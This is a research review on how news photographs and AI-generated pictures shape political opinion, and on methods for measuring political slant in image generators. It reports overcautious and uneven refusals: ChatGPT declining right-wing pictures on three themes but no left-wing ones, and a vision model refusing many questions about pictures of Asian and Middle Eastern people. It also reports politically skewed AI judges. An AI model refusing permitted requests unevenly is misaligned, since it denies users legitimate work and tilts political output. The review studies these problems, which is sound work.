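Scholz and Weidmann (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving?*, used a generative model to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social media pictures of protests. Participants' estimates of crowd size were higher for the enlarged crowds than for the originals, and lower for the reduced ones. So a generated picture can change what people believe about a political event. A protest that looks bigger might also win more support, but the experiment didn't test that.

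In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching generated picture. Some versions had a photo credit or an AI label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants remembered the picture's origin poorly. Because the two pictures matched, the study tests whether artificial origin matters, but not what happens when a generator changes the content, such as by replacing a family with a crowd.

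Greater realism may not help much either. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared a generated video, a long text with generated pictures, a long text alone and a short text. The video fell short of the researchers' expectations.

The most relevant experiment is in *Visual Platforms and Generative AI*, a conference paper from April 2026. It reports that AI-generated visuals shifted Americans' policy preferences in a survey experiment before the 2024 election, but its summary gives no figures. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* also used partisan pictures, but it studied whether people attributed them to AI. Its 1,800 participants evaluated pictures from a pool of forty, half of them generated.

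Findings about photographs probably apply to generated pictures to some extent. Much of the influence of news photographs seems to come from the emotions they arouse, and Dolan (2026), in *AI can generate images that are just as effective*, reports on research in which generated pictures aroused specific emotions just as effectively as traditional photographs did.

### Pictures with and without text

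Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015), in *A Clearer Picture*, ran an experiment with 1,082 American adults on the conflict in the Central African Republic, which they chose because it had received little media attention. One photograph showed victims and suggested an obligation to intervene, while another showed militants and suggested the risks of intervening. Two articles made the same cases in words, and a third was neutral. Participants saw a photograph, an article or both, and then rated their support for military intervention from 1 to 7.

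| What participants saw | Average support, obligation version | Average support, risk version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 4.43 | 4.09 | 0.34 |
| Article alone | 4.66 | 4.57 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Both, compared by the article's version | 4.66 | 4.43 | 0.23 |

The gap of 0.34 between the two photographs is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. It was measured in 230 people and was only just statistically significant. Sympathy appeared to explain it, since the victims aroused more sympathy and participants who felt more sympathy were more willing to support intervention.

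When participants saw a photograph with an article, their support followed the article's framing, and the photograph made no significant difference to it. The photograph did influence their intention to donate, which averaged 2.92 out of 7 when it showed the victims and 2.60 when it showed the militants. However, a combined measure of four intentions (discussing the conflict, donating, signing a petition and protesting) showed no significant effect.

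Powell and colleagues conclude that pictures alone have stronger framing effects than text alone. The evidence for this is weak for opinions, because the difference between the gaps of 0.34 and 0.09 wasn't significant. The difference was significant for intended actions, but partly because participants who read the article about the risks were, unexpectedly, slightly more willing to act than those who read the one about the obligation. The articles alone did shift support for intervention among people who already knew a good deal about the conflict, whereas the photographs' effect didn't depend on such knowledge.

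In a British survey experiment on migration, visual elements also had no effect beyond that of the text. The information made attitudes more favourable, even among people who had voted to leave the European Union. A picture on a poster or a nearly wordless slide can therefore influence opinion more than the same picture above a full article.

### Crowds and individual faces

In 2021, researchers in London published ten studies in which 3,951 European citizens viewed photographs of refugees. The researchers compared award-winning photographs of up to eight people with recognisable faces against photographs of larger groups whose faces were hard to make out.

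In one study, 696 people each looked at 25 photographs of one kind and then decided whether to sign two petitions. Those who had seen large groups were less likely to support a petition in favour of refugees and more likely to support one against them, about seizing their assets. In another study, 443 people chose between computer-generated faces in an imaginary election. After seeing large groups, they shifted slightly towards leaders who looked more dominant and less trustworthy.

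The researchers expected dehumanisation to explain such effects. They measured it by asking how likely refugees were to feel emotions that people consider distinctively human, such as guilt and tenderness. Photographs of large groups lowered these ratings in the first study, but in the second they did so only when the people were at sea. The ratings didn't change significantly in the petition and election studies. Across all four studies, photographs of large groups lowered the ratings by an average of about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

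Pity may be a better explanation. In a further study with 840 people, viewers felt less pity for refugees shown in large groups, and those who felt less pity were more likely to choose the dominant-looking leader.

These results point in a similar direction, but they are less secure than the number of participants suggests. Several only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance. The petition analysis also adjusted for how distressed people felt after seeing the photographs, which the photographs could have affected. And since the large groups also lacked recognisable faces, the studies can't separate the effect of the number of people from the effect of their anonymity. We therefore can't predict from them how viewers would react to a generated picture of forty people with clear, individual faces.

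A US experiment by Madrigal and Soroka suggests that the effect of a picture's framing depends on the viewer. According to the University of Michigan's *News photos shape immigration attitudes* (2021), they randomly gave respondents a news story with a photograph of either a crowd of immigrants or a single immigrant, while a control group saw no story or photograph. The photographs affected people who were generally sensitive to threats, among whom a crowd tended to lower support for immigration and an individual tended to raise it. The university's account doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of the shift.

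A picture's effect also depends on the viewer's ideology. *Visual Portrayals of People in Need* describes three experiments in Sweden, the United States and Britain, with over 4,500 people and 25 news photographs of the Syrian refugee crisis. Liberals were similarly sympathetic whoever appeared in the photograph, while conservatives' compassion depended on the picture. Photographs of individual children increased conservatives' support for refugee aid more than photographs of groups of adults did. According to an LSE blog post, children aroused more empathy in right-wing participants whether or not the children looked distressed.

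People who already favour refugees may have had less room to become more sympathetic, although victim pictures are often assumed to appeal mainly to them. Personality can also affect how people respond. PsyPost's *How empathy and race shape American attitudes toward refugees* (2026) reports that white participants with low general empathy supported refugees less after seeing a Black woman than after seeing a white woman, but the woman's race made no difference to highly empathetic participants.

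### The effect of loaded words

The best study of a loaded term, Djourelova's *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), has a more realistic design than these experiments. It examined what happened after the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose articles many American outlets reprint, banned "illegal immigrant". Some outlets relied on AP articles much more than others, so Djourelova could compare changes in their language and in their audiences' opinions. An earlier version of the paper found that articles with the term fell by 28 percent in outlets that relied on AP, relative to other outlets.

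People exposed to the ban through local media became significantly less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants. Opinions on other issues didn't change in the same way, which makes it less likely that these audiences were becoming more liberal in general. A comparable test for pictures would need something like a news agency stopping its supply of photographs of crowds at fences.

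Explicit arguments can have larger effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written messages about policies shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The gap between Powell and colleagues' two photographs was about 6 percent of their scale. But that gap compares two opposing pictures, so each may have moved people less from where they started. The messages also contained explicit arguments about what to think of a policy, which a picture can't provide.

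### What survey experiments leave out

Experiments usually show people pictures in a survey and question them straight afterwards, whereas people scrolling through a news feed can ignore a picture altogether. Powell and colleagues displayed each photograph without text for ten seconds. The London researchers displayed each photograph for three seconds and then asked participants how distressing it was.

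For *Picture power?*, Powell, van der Meer and Peralta built an imitation social media feed with stories on immigration and gun control. Headlines influenced which stories people selected far more than pictures did. If real viewers pay less attention to pictures than the participants did, pictures may have smaller effects outside the laboratory.

Repetition could make the effects of framing larger. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, found that people judged pictures they had already seen to be more credible than new ones, whether the pictures were genuine or generated. A popular generator that draws much the same scene for millions of users might have a similar effect, although its pictures would not be identical. People may also find a picture credible without agreeing with the policy it seems to favour.

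It is also unclear how long the effects last. The London researchers and Powell and colleagues took no later measurements, but research on other kinds of persuasion shows that it can be done. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested arguments for immigration from chatbots and from a human advocate on video, surveying 5,198 people at first and 3,412 of them again five weeks later. The same design would work for pictures if researchers recruited enough people to allow for dropouts.

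The response to the photographs of Alan Kurdi, the drowned Syrian boy, suggests that even a strong reaction to a picture can fade. The Migration Policy Institute credits the photographs with a sharp rise in donations and more welcoming policies in Canada, Germany and Britain. It says the shift was short-lived, especially after the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels and the assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. Because so much happened within a few months, nobody can isolate the effect of the photographs or say how long it would otherwise have lasted.

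### The person who asks and the people who see the picture later

The participants in these experiments saw pictures that somebody else chose. A person who types a prompt chooses the subject, knows the picture is generated and can reject it. Someone who asks for "illegal immigrants" and gets a crowd at a fence may have expected that, so the picture might confirm an opinion without changing it. A pupil with no settled view could be easier to influence.

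The nearest evidence comes from people who searched for pictures. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that online pictures were more gender-biased than online text. According to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, the researchers analysed over a million pictures and billions of words, covering about 3,500 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". They then asked 450 people to look up occupations on Google Images or Google News and report which gender they associated with each. Those who searched for images were more likely to report gender biases, and their stronger unconscious bias seemed to last for days, according to The Independent's *Pictures on the internet show dramatic gender bias, study finds*.

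*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* describes a later experiment with 459 people, which found that searching for pictures of occupations also strengthened age-related gender bias in beliefs and hiring preferences. Like users of an image generator, the participants typed a request and looked at the results. But they saw search results, often many pictures at once, and the outcome was a belief about who does a job. A page of male bankers can be rough evidence that most bankers are men, but whether a country should admit more people also depends on values, so a picture of a crowd at a fence doesn't provide the same kind of evidence.

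Researchers can also survey the people who make pictures. In the survey in *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), users rated how much an interface had made them rethink their mental picture of subjects such as "a gun owner" and "a migrant crossing the US border". Tests of ordinary generators could include the same question and another about policy.

Later viewers don't see the prompt or the rejected versions. A campaigner who generates twenty pictures and publishes the most frightening adds their own slant to the generator's, while the pupil who uses the first picture on a slide mainly passes on the generator's. The Migration Policy Institute warns that creators can't control how others reuse published pictures of migration. Somebody could copy an illustration from a careful article and post it without the text, and Powell and colleagues found that a picture shown without text could influence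 opinion.

### Neutrality of effect as a standard

Neutrality of effect requires pictures to move opinion equally towards each side, but checking this for individual pictures would be very expensive. A simple experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing one picture against one baseline, separately for people on the left and on the right, would take nearly 6,300 people. Powell and colleagues had about 115 people for each photograph shown alone, although detecting an effect of the size they found takes about 230. A generator makes a new picture for every request, so a developer could at best test samples.

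The result would also depend on who took part. If a picture of a child makes conservatives more supportive of refugee aid but doesn't change liberals' views, its average effect depends on the share of each group in the sample. The same picture could therefore pass the test in one city but not in another. The result could also depend on where the picture appears, such as above a long article or on a poster.

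Predictions might make testing cheaper. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a system that turns each political picture into 1,666 numbers, representing features such as layout, protest signs and police, and uses them to predict how different audiences will react. A developer could screen many pictures this way, but would still need experiments to learn how those reactions relate to changes of opinion.

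Small effects can still matter when a generator serves a very large number of people. The effects of a tilt toward one side add up across users, while the effects of echoing each user's own views may partly cancel out, even if each side becomes more confident. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about a small tilt than the effect of any single picture would suggest.

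## How to measure political slant in generated images

Even a small slant is worth detecting, but counting crowds, flags or smiles isn't enough to detect it. A tester also has to know what each side's imagery looks like and have a person or a program judge how closely the generated pictures resemble it.

*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) used AI models for both jobs. It is one of the few studies to compare generated pictures directly with left-wing and right-wing versions of the same subject.

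### A comparison test with DALL-E 3

Motoki and colleagues took 19 themes from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In January and February 2024, they asked ChatGPT for three artistic pictures of each theme, one from a general perspective, one from a left-wing perspective and one from a right-wing perspective. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, wrote a prompt for each of the 57 pictures and passed it to DALL-E 3.

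The test counts the default as leaning left on a theme if the general picture resembles the left-wing picture more than the right-wing one. The researchers gave all three pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could analyse images, in a new chat. They asked it to rate how similar the general picture's message was to that of each of the others, from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 made the same comparison using only the prompts that ChatGPT had written for DALL-E 3. Gemini couldn't score the pictures because at the time it refused to analyse images containing people.

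| Scorer | Material compared | Average gap in favour of the left, all themes | Government size and services: similarity to left / right | US military supremacy: similarity to left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Pictures | 23.9 points | 75% / 30% | 20% / 85% |
| GPT-4 | Prompts | 26.6 points | 85% / 20% | 40% / 70% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Prompts | 25.5 points | 80% / 20% | 70% / 50% |

On average, the general version was closer to the left-wing version by 23.9 to 26.6 points. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in these averages, were 4.6 to 6.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the direction depended on the theme. For US military supremacy, two of the three scorers found the general version closer to the right-wing one. The general and right-wing pictures both showed aircraft carriers with fighter jets, while the left-wing picture showed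 a technological Grim Reaper among military equipment and peace protesters.

ChatGPT also refused to make the right-wing picture for three themes: racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and acceptance of transgender people. It didn't refuse to make the left-wing picture for any theme. When asked why, it said such a picture could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". The researchers later obtained right-wing pictures for all three themes and found nothing in them that could justify a refusal. This is good evidence that the refusals were too broad, although those pictures may not match what the original requests would have produced.

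For the main comparison, the researchers replaced the three missing pictures with ones from a "moderate right-wing perspective". A moderate picture is probably closer to the general one than an ordinary right-wing picture would have been. If so, the substitution slightly reduced the average gap, and the test understated the difference it was meant to detect.

### Problems with the design

Each comparison used only one picture per perspective, although Motoki and colleagues collected 20 short essays for each theme and perspective. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, which reports an experiment with 8,700 pictures of politicians from three generators, warns that auditors need very large samples because the output is largely random. Motoki and colleagues saw similar randomness in text. When they had GPT-4 answer the Pew questionnaire 200 times, the running average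 for some questions swung from right-wing to left-wing before settling after about 100 rounds.

This affects the average less than the individual themes, because random errors partly cancel out over 19 themes and the standard error reflects what remains. But the finding about military supremacy depends on three pictures, and a second set might have reversed it. For comparison, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,344 pictures from three generators, collected them at two times, and registered their analysis in advance. A political study could use the same design.

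The left-wing and right-wing pictures show ChatGPT's idea of each perspective, and generating more pictures wouldn't change that. Its right-wing picture of government size was in black and white and suggested an oppressive state that keeps its people poor. A conservative illustrator might have drawn a shopkeeper buried in forms, or a couple pleased with a smaller tax bill. If ChatGPT caricatures one side and draws the other sympathetically, the default picture will look closer to the sympathetic version even if most people would consider it neutral. Caricaturing one side is also a kind of slant, but the test set out to measure the slant of the default picture.

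The scores may also have reflected the pictures' mood. On government size, the general and left-wing pictures were colourful and showed a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing one was sombre. On military supremacy, the left-wing picture was grim, and the general picture matched the right-wing one. In both cases, GPT-4V paired the general picture with the less gloomy alternative. Generators may draw any theme fairly cheerfully unless told otherwise. If so, the picture for the side that dislikes the theme will differ from the other two. The left is more likely to celebrate a theme such as "transgender acceptance in society", so a list with many such themes could produce a gap in favour of the left through mood alone.

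A tester could check this by requesting a hopeful and a worried picture from each side. For government size, the left-wing pictures might show a new clinic (hopeful) and a closed library (worried), and the right-wing pictures a thriving small business (hopeful) and a queue at a government office (worried). If the general picture resembles both hopeful pictures, the scores reflect mood, but if it resembles both left-wing pictures, the lean is political.

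OpenAI's models also scored the output of OpenAI's models. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), a study of models that describe and redraw pictures, says that automated judges are known to rate their own output too favourably, so it included a judge that had taken no part in the task. Gemini has a similar role here, and its average of 25.5 points makes it unlikely that favouritism by OpenAI's models explains the whole gap. But Gemini read only the prompts, so its score doesn't reflect anything that DALL-E 3 added.

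The order of the pictures might matter too. The paper lists them as general, left-wing and right-wing, and its description of the method doesn't mention shuffling. If the order was fixed, a scorer that tended to match the first two pictures would have pushed every theme to the left. Shuffling is easy, so later tests should do it.

DALL-E 3 is also an old model, and many newer tests of political slant concern text. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post investigation of six leading models. GPT-5.5's answers skewed the most, to the left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93 percent of cases. These results don't show how current image generators depict the same issues.

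### Human coders

The oldest alternative is to have trained people describe each picture according to written rules. Two or more people code the same pictures independently, and their agreement shows how far the results depend on the individual coder. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who mark nearly everything "no" will agree most of the time whatever they see. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

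kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

For *Visual framing at scale*, two coders classified 245 news photographs of Black Lives Matter protests without seeing which outlet had published them. They decided whether each photograph emphasised confrontation and disorder (the "protest paradigm"), solidarity among the protesters, or neither. They agreed on the protest paradigm for 95.5 percent of the photographs, and the reported kappa of 0.87 implies that they would have agreed on about 65 percent by chance. Kappa for solidarity was 0.81. Both values are high for a judgement about what a picture means.

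Agreement was much lower in Arora, Yadav and colleagues' *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025). Two of the researchers coded 600 news images on many topics, choosing one or more of 15 frames for each, such as economic, security or cultural identity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.393, while content analysts usually want at least 0.67. The researchers also used the Jaccard index, which gives credit for partial agreement by dividing the number of frames that both coders chose by the number that either chose. If one coder picks "security" and "crime" and the other picks only "security", they score 0.5. The Jaccard index for the 600 images was 0.614.

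The protest coders had an easier task because they had one subject and two sharply contrasting frames. Testers who want reliable codes for generated pictures should probably write separate rules for each issue. They also need separate rules to decide which side a frame favours, because a photograph of protesters fighting the police may help conservatives if the march is for Black Lives Matter and progressives if it is against abortion.

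People find the political direction of a picture harder to judge than its contents. For *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, Thomas and Kovashka (2019) showed American crowd workers 3,237 images from partisan news sites. At least three workers judged whether each image favoured the left, favoured the right or was unclear. A majority agreed on left or right for only 993 images, or 31 percent. The workers often relied on a well-known politician or on words in the picture, such as those on a protest sign. A generated picture of "border security" may contain neither, so testers should expect many "unclear" verdicts and record them instead of forcing a choice between left and right.

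Coding an image's visible features separately from its overall frame can show which features influence how judges classify the frame. In *Visual framing at scale*, the presence of police multiplied the odds that a photograph belonged to the protest paradigm by about 31, and visible conflict between police and protesters multiplied them by about 43. Colour contrast and saturation, which the researchers measured with software, did not clearly affect the classification. The same analysis of generated images would help show whether judges were responding to political content or to incidental features such as a dark sky.

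### Photographs from partisan outlets

A tester can collect pictures that each side has published instead of asking a model to imagine each side's imagery. Arora and colleagues gathered about 500,000 articles with images that American news outlets published between May 2023 and April 2024. They used ratings from AllSides, which rates news outlets from left to right, and had Pixtral-12B, an open vision model, identify the frames in each image.

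On immigration, right-leaning outlets used the security frame more than left-leaning and centrist ones, in both words and pictures. Their articles also more often presented immigrants as an economic burden or a threat to national security, while left-leaning and centrist articles put more emphasis on a humanitarian crisis. On crime and war, pictures from outlets of every leaning showed little besides crime and security frames. A collection like this could therefore help a tester judge pictures of immigration, but would be much less useful for pictures of crime.

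A tester could turn these differences into a score. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of right-leaning outlets' immigration pictures have a security frame, compared with 15 percent of left-leaning outlets'. A generated picture with that frame is twice as typical of the right as of the left. One such picture doesn't prove a right-wing slant, since left-leaning outlets publish plenty of them too, but the differences add up over many pictures.

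Thomas and Kovashka assembled a larger collection for the same purpose, with 1.08 million unique images from left-wing and right-wing sites. They trained a model to predict which side had published an image, and it was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. On images that a majority of crowd workers had classified as left or right, accuracy fell to 62.0 percent. Part of the difficulty is that an image's slant can differ from its publisher's, as when a left-wing site publishes a right-wing image to criticise it. Images from opposite sides can also look alike. In the researchers' example, two images about border control both contained fire, but the fire in the left-wing site's image was burning an effigy of Donald Trump.

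Such a model can also make more mistakes about one side than the other. It correctly classified 87.3 percent of CNN's pictures but only 60.7 percent of those from Breitbart, a right-wing site. If a tester gave it 50 pictures from each, it would label about 63 as left-wing and 37 as right-wing. Two outlets don't represent two political sides, and accuracy on other right-wing sites was higher. Still, a tester needs to know the error rate for each side before using any automatic judge.

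Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, measure slant by changing one feature of a picture and keeping the rest the same. They collected 63,188 photographs of 30 American politicians, published by 20 news outlets between 2011 and 2021. They trained a model to predict which outlet had used a photograph, given the picture, the accompanying text, the politician and the date. It was right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent without the picture and 5 percent for a random guess. They then used a generative model to add a smile to a politician's photograph and checked how the predictions changed.

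One example started with an unsmiling photograph of Trump from the *Washington Post*. The model rated the *Post* about 11 times as likely as the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning outlet, to have used it. When Trump's expression was changed to a smile, the model rated the *Daily Mail* about six times as likely as the *Post*. Everything else was meant to stay the same, so the smile must account for the shift in ratings.

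To turn this into a measure of slant, Mosaffa and colleagues compare each outlet with Reuters, which they treat as neutral:

visual slant = log(p_outlet / p_Reuters) with the smile − log(p_outlet / p_Reuters) without it

Here p is the predicted probability that an outlet used the picture. A positive value means a smile makes the picture more typical of the outlet, relative to Reuters.

| Politicians | Three most Democratic-leaning outlets | Three most Republican-leaning outlets |
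|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Republicans | −0.45 | 0.43 |

A value of 0.43 means that a smile typically multiplies the odds that a picture came from that outlet rather than Reuters by about 1.5, and a value of −0.45 means that it multiplies them by about 0.64. Both groups of outlets therefore favoured smiling pictures of their own side's politicians by similar amounts.

This method deals well with the problem of mood. Mosaffa and colleagues point out that software meant to detect smiles may partly detect brightness, because bright pictures often contain happy people. They checked that adding a smile had not significantly changed the brightness or colourfulness of their pictures. A tester could similarly take a generated picture of a border, replace the guard with a clerk, keep the weather the same, and ask which outlets would be more likely to publish each version.

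The method is harder to apply to issues than to politicians. A smile flatters almost any politician, but it isn't obvious whether an image of a smiling migrant favours the left or the right. Raz's objection that there is always more than one possible baseline also applies to the choice of Reuters. Mosaffa and colleagues note that a different baseline would change each outlet's slant score, but not the gap between any two outlets.

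Any collection of news photographs also covers only events that photographers attended, and it goes out of date. Thomas and Kovashka's pictures are at least seven years old, so they may include nothing comparable to a generated image of a current dispute.

### Vision models as judges

Vision models can judge thousands of pictures in an afternoon, so developers have a strong incentive to use them. The models are most reliable on concrete questions. *Visual framing at scale* tested whether GPT-4o could identify police, protesters, weapons and similar features in 40 photographs. The study ran the model 20 times and compared its most frequent answers with answers agreed by two people. Agreement (kappa) was 1.00 for the presence of police and of protesters, and 0.75 for conflict between them.

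Broader judgements are less reliable:

- In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 66.5 percent of verdicts about whether an image output was correct. Chance agreement was near 50 percent, so the model covered only about a third of the distance to perfect agreement.
- In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model's scores for generated images had a correlation of 0.575 with the average of three human raters.
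- In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on workplace tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked text much as people did, with a correlation of 0.79. For visual work the correlation was −0.26, so its ranking tended slightly the opposite way. The comparison used only 24 items of each kind.

None of these tests covered politics, where human raters also disagree. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* calls agreement among people the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective questions. Arora and colleagues' vision model shared at least one frame with the human coders in 84.2 percent of images, but the standard was generous, because the model got credit for matching any frame that either coder had chosen and the coders often disagreed.

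Models can also rely on superficial cues. Arora and colleagues noticed that their model tended to label an image as having an economic frame whenever somebody in it wore professional clothes, apparently because it associated such clothes with wealth, so they instructed it not to. A model judging political slant might similarly label every picture with a uniform as right-wing, including one of a border guard carrying a child.

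A judge's own political leaning is a more serious problem, because it skews the ratings of many pictures in the same direction. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that language models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. These studies used text, but if vision models have the same tendencies, they might classify a neutral picture as left-wing and fail to recognise far-right imagery.

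In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) tested six vision models for such leanings. They showed the models pictures on 19 topics, including feminism, gun control and immigration policy, and asked neutral questions about the pictures. They asked each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then multiplied a measure of how uniform a model's answers were by a measure of how far those answers differed from the other models' answers. A high product means that a model keeps giving an answer that the others don't.

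The method flagged 142 cases, about 1.2 percent of the total, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. Two small open models, InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5, gave favourable answers about feminism whatever the picture or question. Some models also declined to answer much more often about certain groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1 percent about pictures of Middle Eastern people. If a model like this judged images for slant, it would exclude pictures of some groups more often than others, and the remaining pictures might not represent what the generator draws.

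Liao and colleagues flagged no cases on gun control or immigration policy, but the models may still have been slanted on these issues, because the method flags a model only when it differs from the others. For example, all six models gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, so none was flagged. If every available vision model rates neutral pictures of immigration as slightly left-wing, comparing the models with each other won't reveal the error. To detect it, testers need people to judge the pictures, or pictures whose politics they already know.

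A sensible approach is to have models record what is in a picture, such as how many people it shows, whether guards are present and whether faces are visible. People from both sides of the issue would then judge which side those details favour.

### Panels from both sides

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the largest test of this kind so far, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. They compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

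The same procedure would work for pictures. People from each side would see a picture without the prompt and say whether it favours the left, the right or neither. The prompt should be hidden because text influences their answers. When Thomas and Kovashka's crowd workers read the article that went with an image, many changed their verdict from "unclear" to the side that had published it. A panel that saw the words "border security" might judge the phrase instead of the picture.

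*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that people may answer such surveys insincerely to send a partisan message. A Republican who thinks technology companies are hostile might call every picture left-wing. The objection is weaker when both sides agree that the pictures lean left, because Democrats have little partisan reason to say so. It would be much stronger if each side said the pictures favoured the other.

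Testers should therefore report each side's judgements separately before combining them. Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 progressives judge the same picture. Among the conservatives, 50 say it favours the left, 20 the right and 30 neither. Among the progressives, 10 say left, 70 right and 20 neither. The combined totals of 60 for the left and 90 for the right suggest a modest lean to the right, which hides that each side tended to think the picture favoured its opponents.

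Asking a panel whether an image is slanted is different from asking whether it meets maximum equal approval, Stray's standard for a neutral answer. A picture of a grey gavel in fog, for example, might favour neither side and still annoy both. Researchers can learn more by asking the same people both which side a picture favours and whether it treats their own side fairly.

Panels are affordable, at least for periodic tests. Thomas and Kovashka paid $4,771 for 14,327 sets of judgements, or about 33 cents each. At that rate, 30 sets of judgements for each of 200 pictures would cost about $2,000. Rates have probably risen since 2019, and recruiting a balanced panel costs more than hiring whoever is available, but a company that sells an image generator could still afford one.

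### A slant index

Once people have judged the pictures, a simple index can summarise the results. Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures for "border security", a term that the American right favours. The panel's majority verdict is right-leaning for 62 pictures, left-leaning for 18 and neither for 20. The index subtracts the left-leaning pictures from the right-leaning ones and divides by the total:

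S = (62 − 18) / 100 = 0.44

S is 1 if every picture leans right, −1 if every picture leans left, and 0 if the two kinds are equally common. The choice of sign is arbitrary.

The standard error shows how much S would typically vary if the tester generated another 100 pictures. Each picture counts as 1, 0 or −1, so the variance of a single picture's score is the share of pictures that lean either way, minus the square of S:

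variance = 0.80 − 0.44² = 0.606

standard error = √(0.606 / 100) = 0.08

The 95 percent range, about two standard errors on either side of S, runs from 0.29 to 0.59, so the pictures for this term clearly lean right. With only four pictures and the same variance, the standard error would be 0.39, nearly as large as S. Many tools return four pictures per request, so a screenshot of a single set is poor evidence of slant in either direction.

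The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. Elhosary's pictures came in near-identical sets of four, so they were not. If the 100 pictures came from 25 requests and the four from each request were exactly alike, the tester would have only 25 independent observations, and the standard error would double to 0.16. Making 100 separate requests avoids most of this problem.

Very different generators can have an S of 0. One might produce 50 right-leaning and 50 left-leaning pictures, and another might produce 100 pictures that lean neither way. Testers should therefore publish S alongside the share of pictures that lean in either direction, which is 100 percent for the first generator and 0 percent for the second.

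### Telling an echo from a tilt

The tester also has to try a term that the left prefers, such as "humane border policy", to tell whether the score of 0.44 for "border security" reflects an echo or a tilt. The table gives results for two imaginary generators, each tested with 100 pictures per term.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| S for "border security" | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| S for "humane border policy" | −0.40 | −0.05 |
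| Difference between the terms | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Average of the terms | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Generator A's pictures lean right for the right's term and left for the left's by almost the same amount, so its average is close to zero. Generator B's pictures also change with the wording, but they lean right for the right's term and are roughly neutral for the left's. Its average of 0.20 is a tilt to the right, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the standard error is about 0.06. A tester who had tried only "border security" would have given both generators the same score.

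The difference between the terms is easier to measure than the average, for the same reason that Mosaffa and colleagues' gaps between outlets didn't depend on Reuters. Suppose the judge is a vision model that rates every picture as more left-wing than it is, lowering each score by 0.20. Generator B's scores become 0.24 and −0.25. The difference is still 0.49, but the average is now about zero, so the results no longer show the tilt. A biased judge can therefore measure an echo fairly well but miss a tilt, or report one that doesn't exist. Before testing for tilt, the tester should check that the judge gives a score near zero to a set of pictures that a balanced panel considers neutral.

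A judge who often mixes up left and right, without favouring either, moves all the scores towards zero, which makes both the echo and the tilt look smaller.

The two terms also have to be about equally loaded. If the tester had paired "humane border policy" with "stopping the invasion", the stronger right-wing phrase might have moved the average to the right. Testing several pairs reduces the influence of any one phrase, and a panel from both sides can rate how strongly each phrase favours a side before the tester generates any pictures.

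Adding a plain term such as "border policy" would show whether generator B's tilt depends on loaded wording. If the generator scores about 0.20 for the plain term, the tilt is present even when the user takes no side. If it scores about zero, the generator is neutral by default but responds more strongly to the right's wording than to the left's. A developer could address the first fault by changing what the generator draws for plain prompts, and the second by changing how the system handles loaded terms.

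Refused requests produce no picture, so they don't enter the index. If a generator refuses the 30 most strongly right-leaning requests out of 100 and draws the rest, S will look more left-wing or more neutral than the requests were, and the score won't show why. Testers should report the number of refusals for each side's term next to S. In the study by Motoki and colleagues, the refusal count was three to none, a difference the similarity scores couldn't show.

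Testers should also publish a separate score for each issue, since an overall average could hide opposite slants on immigration and gun control.

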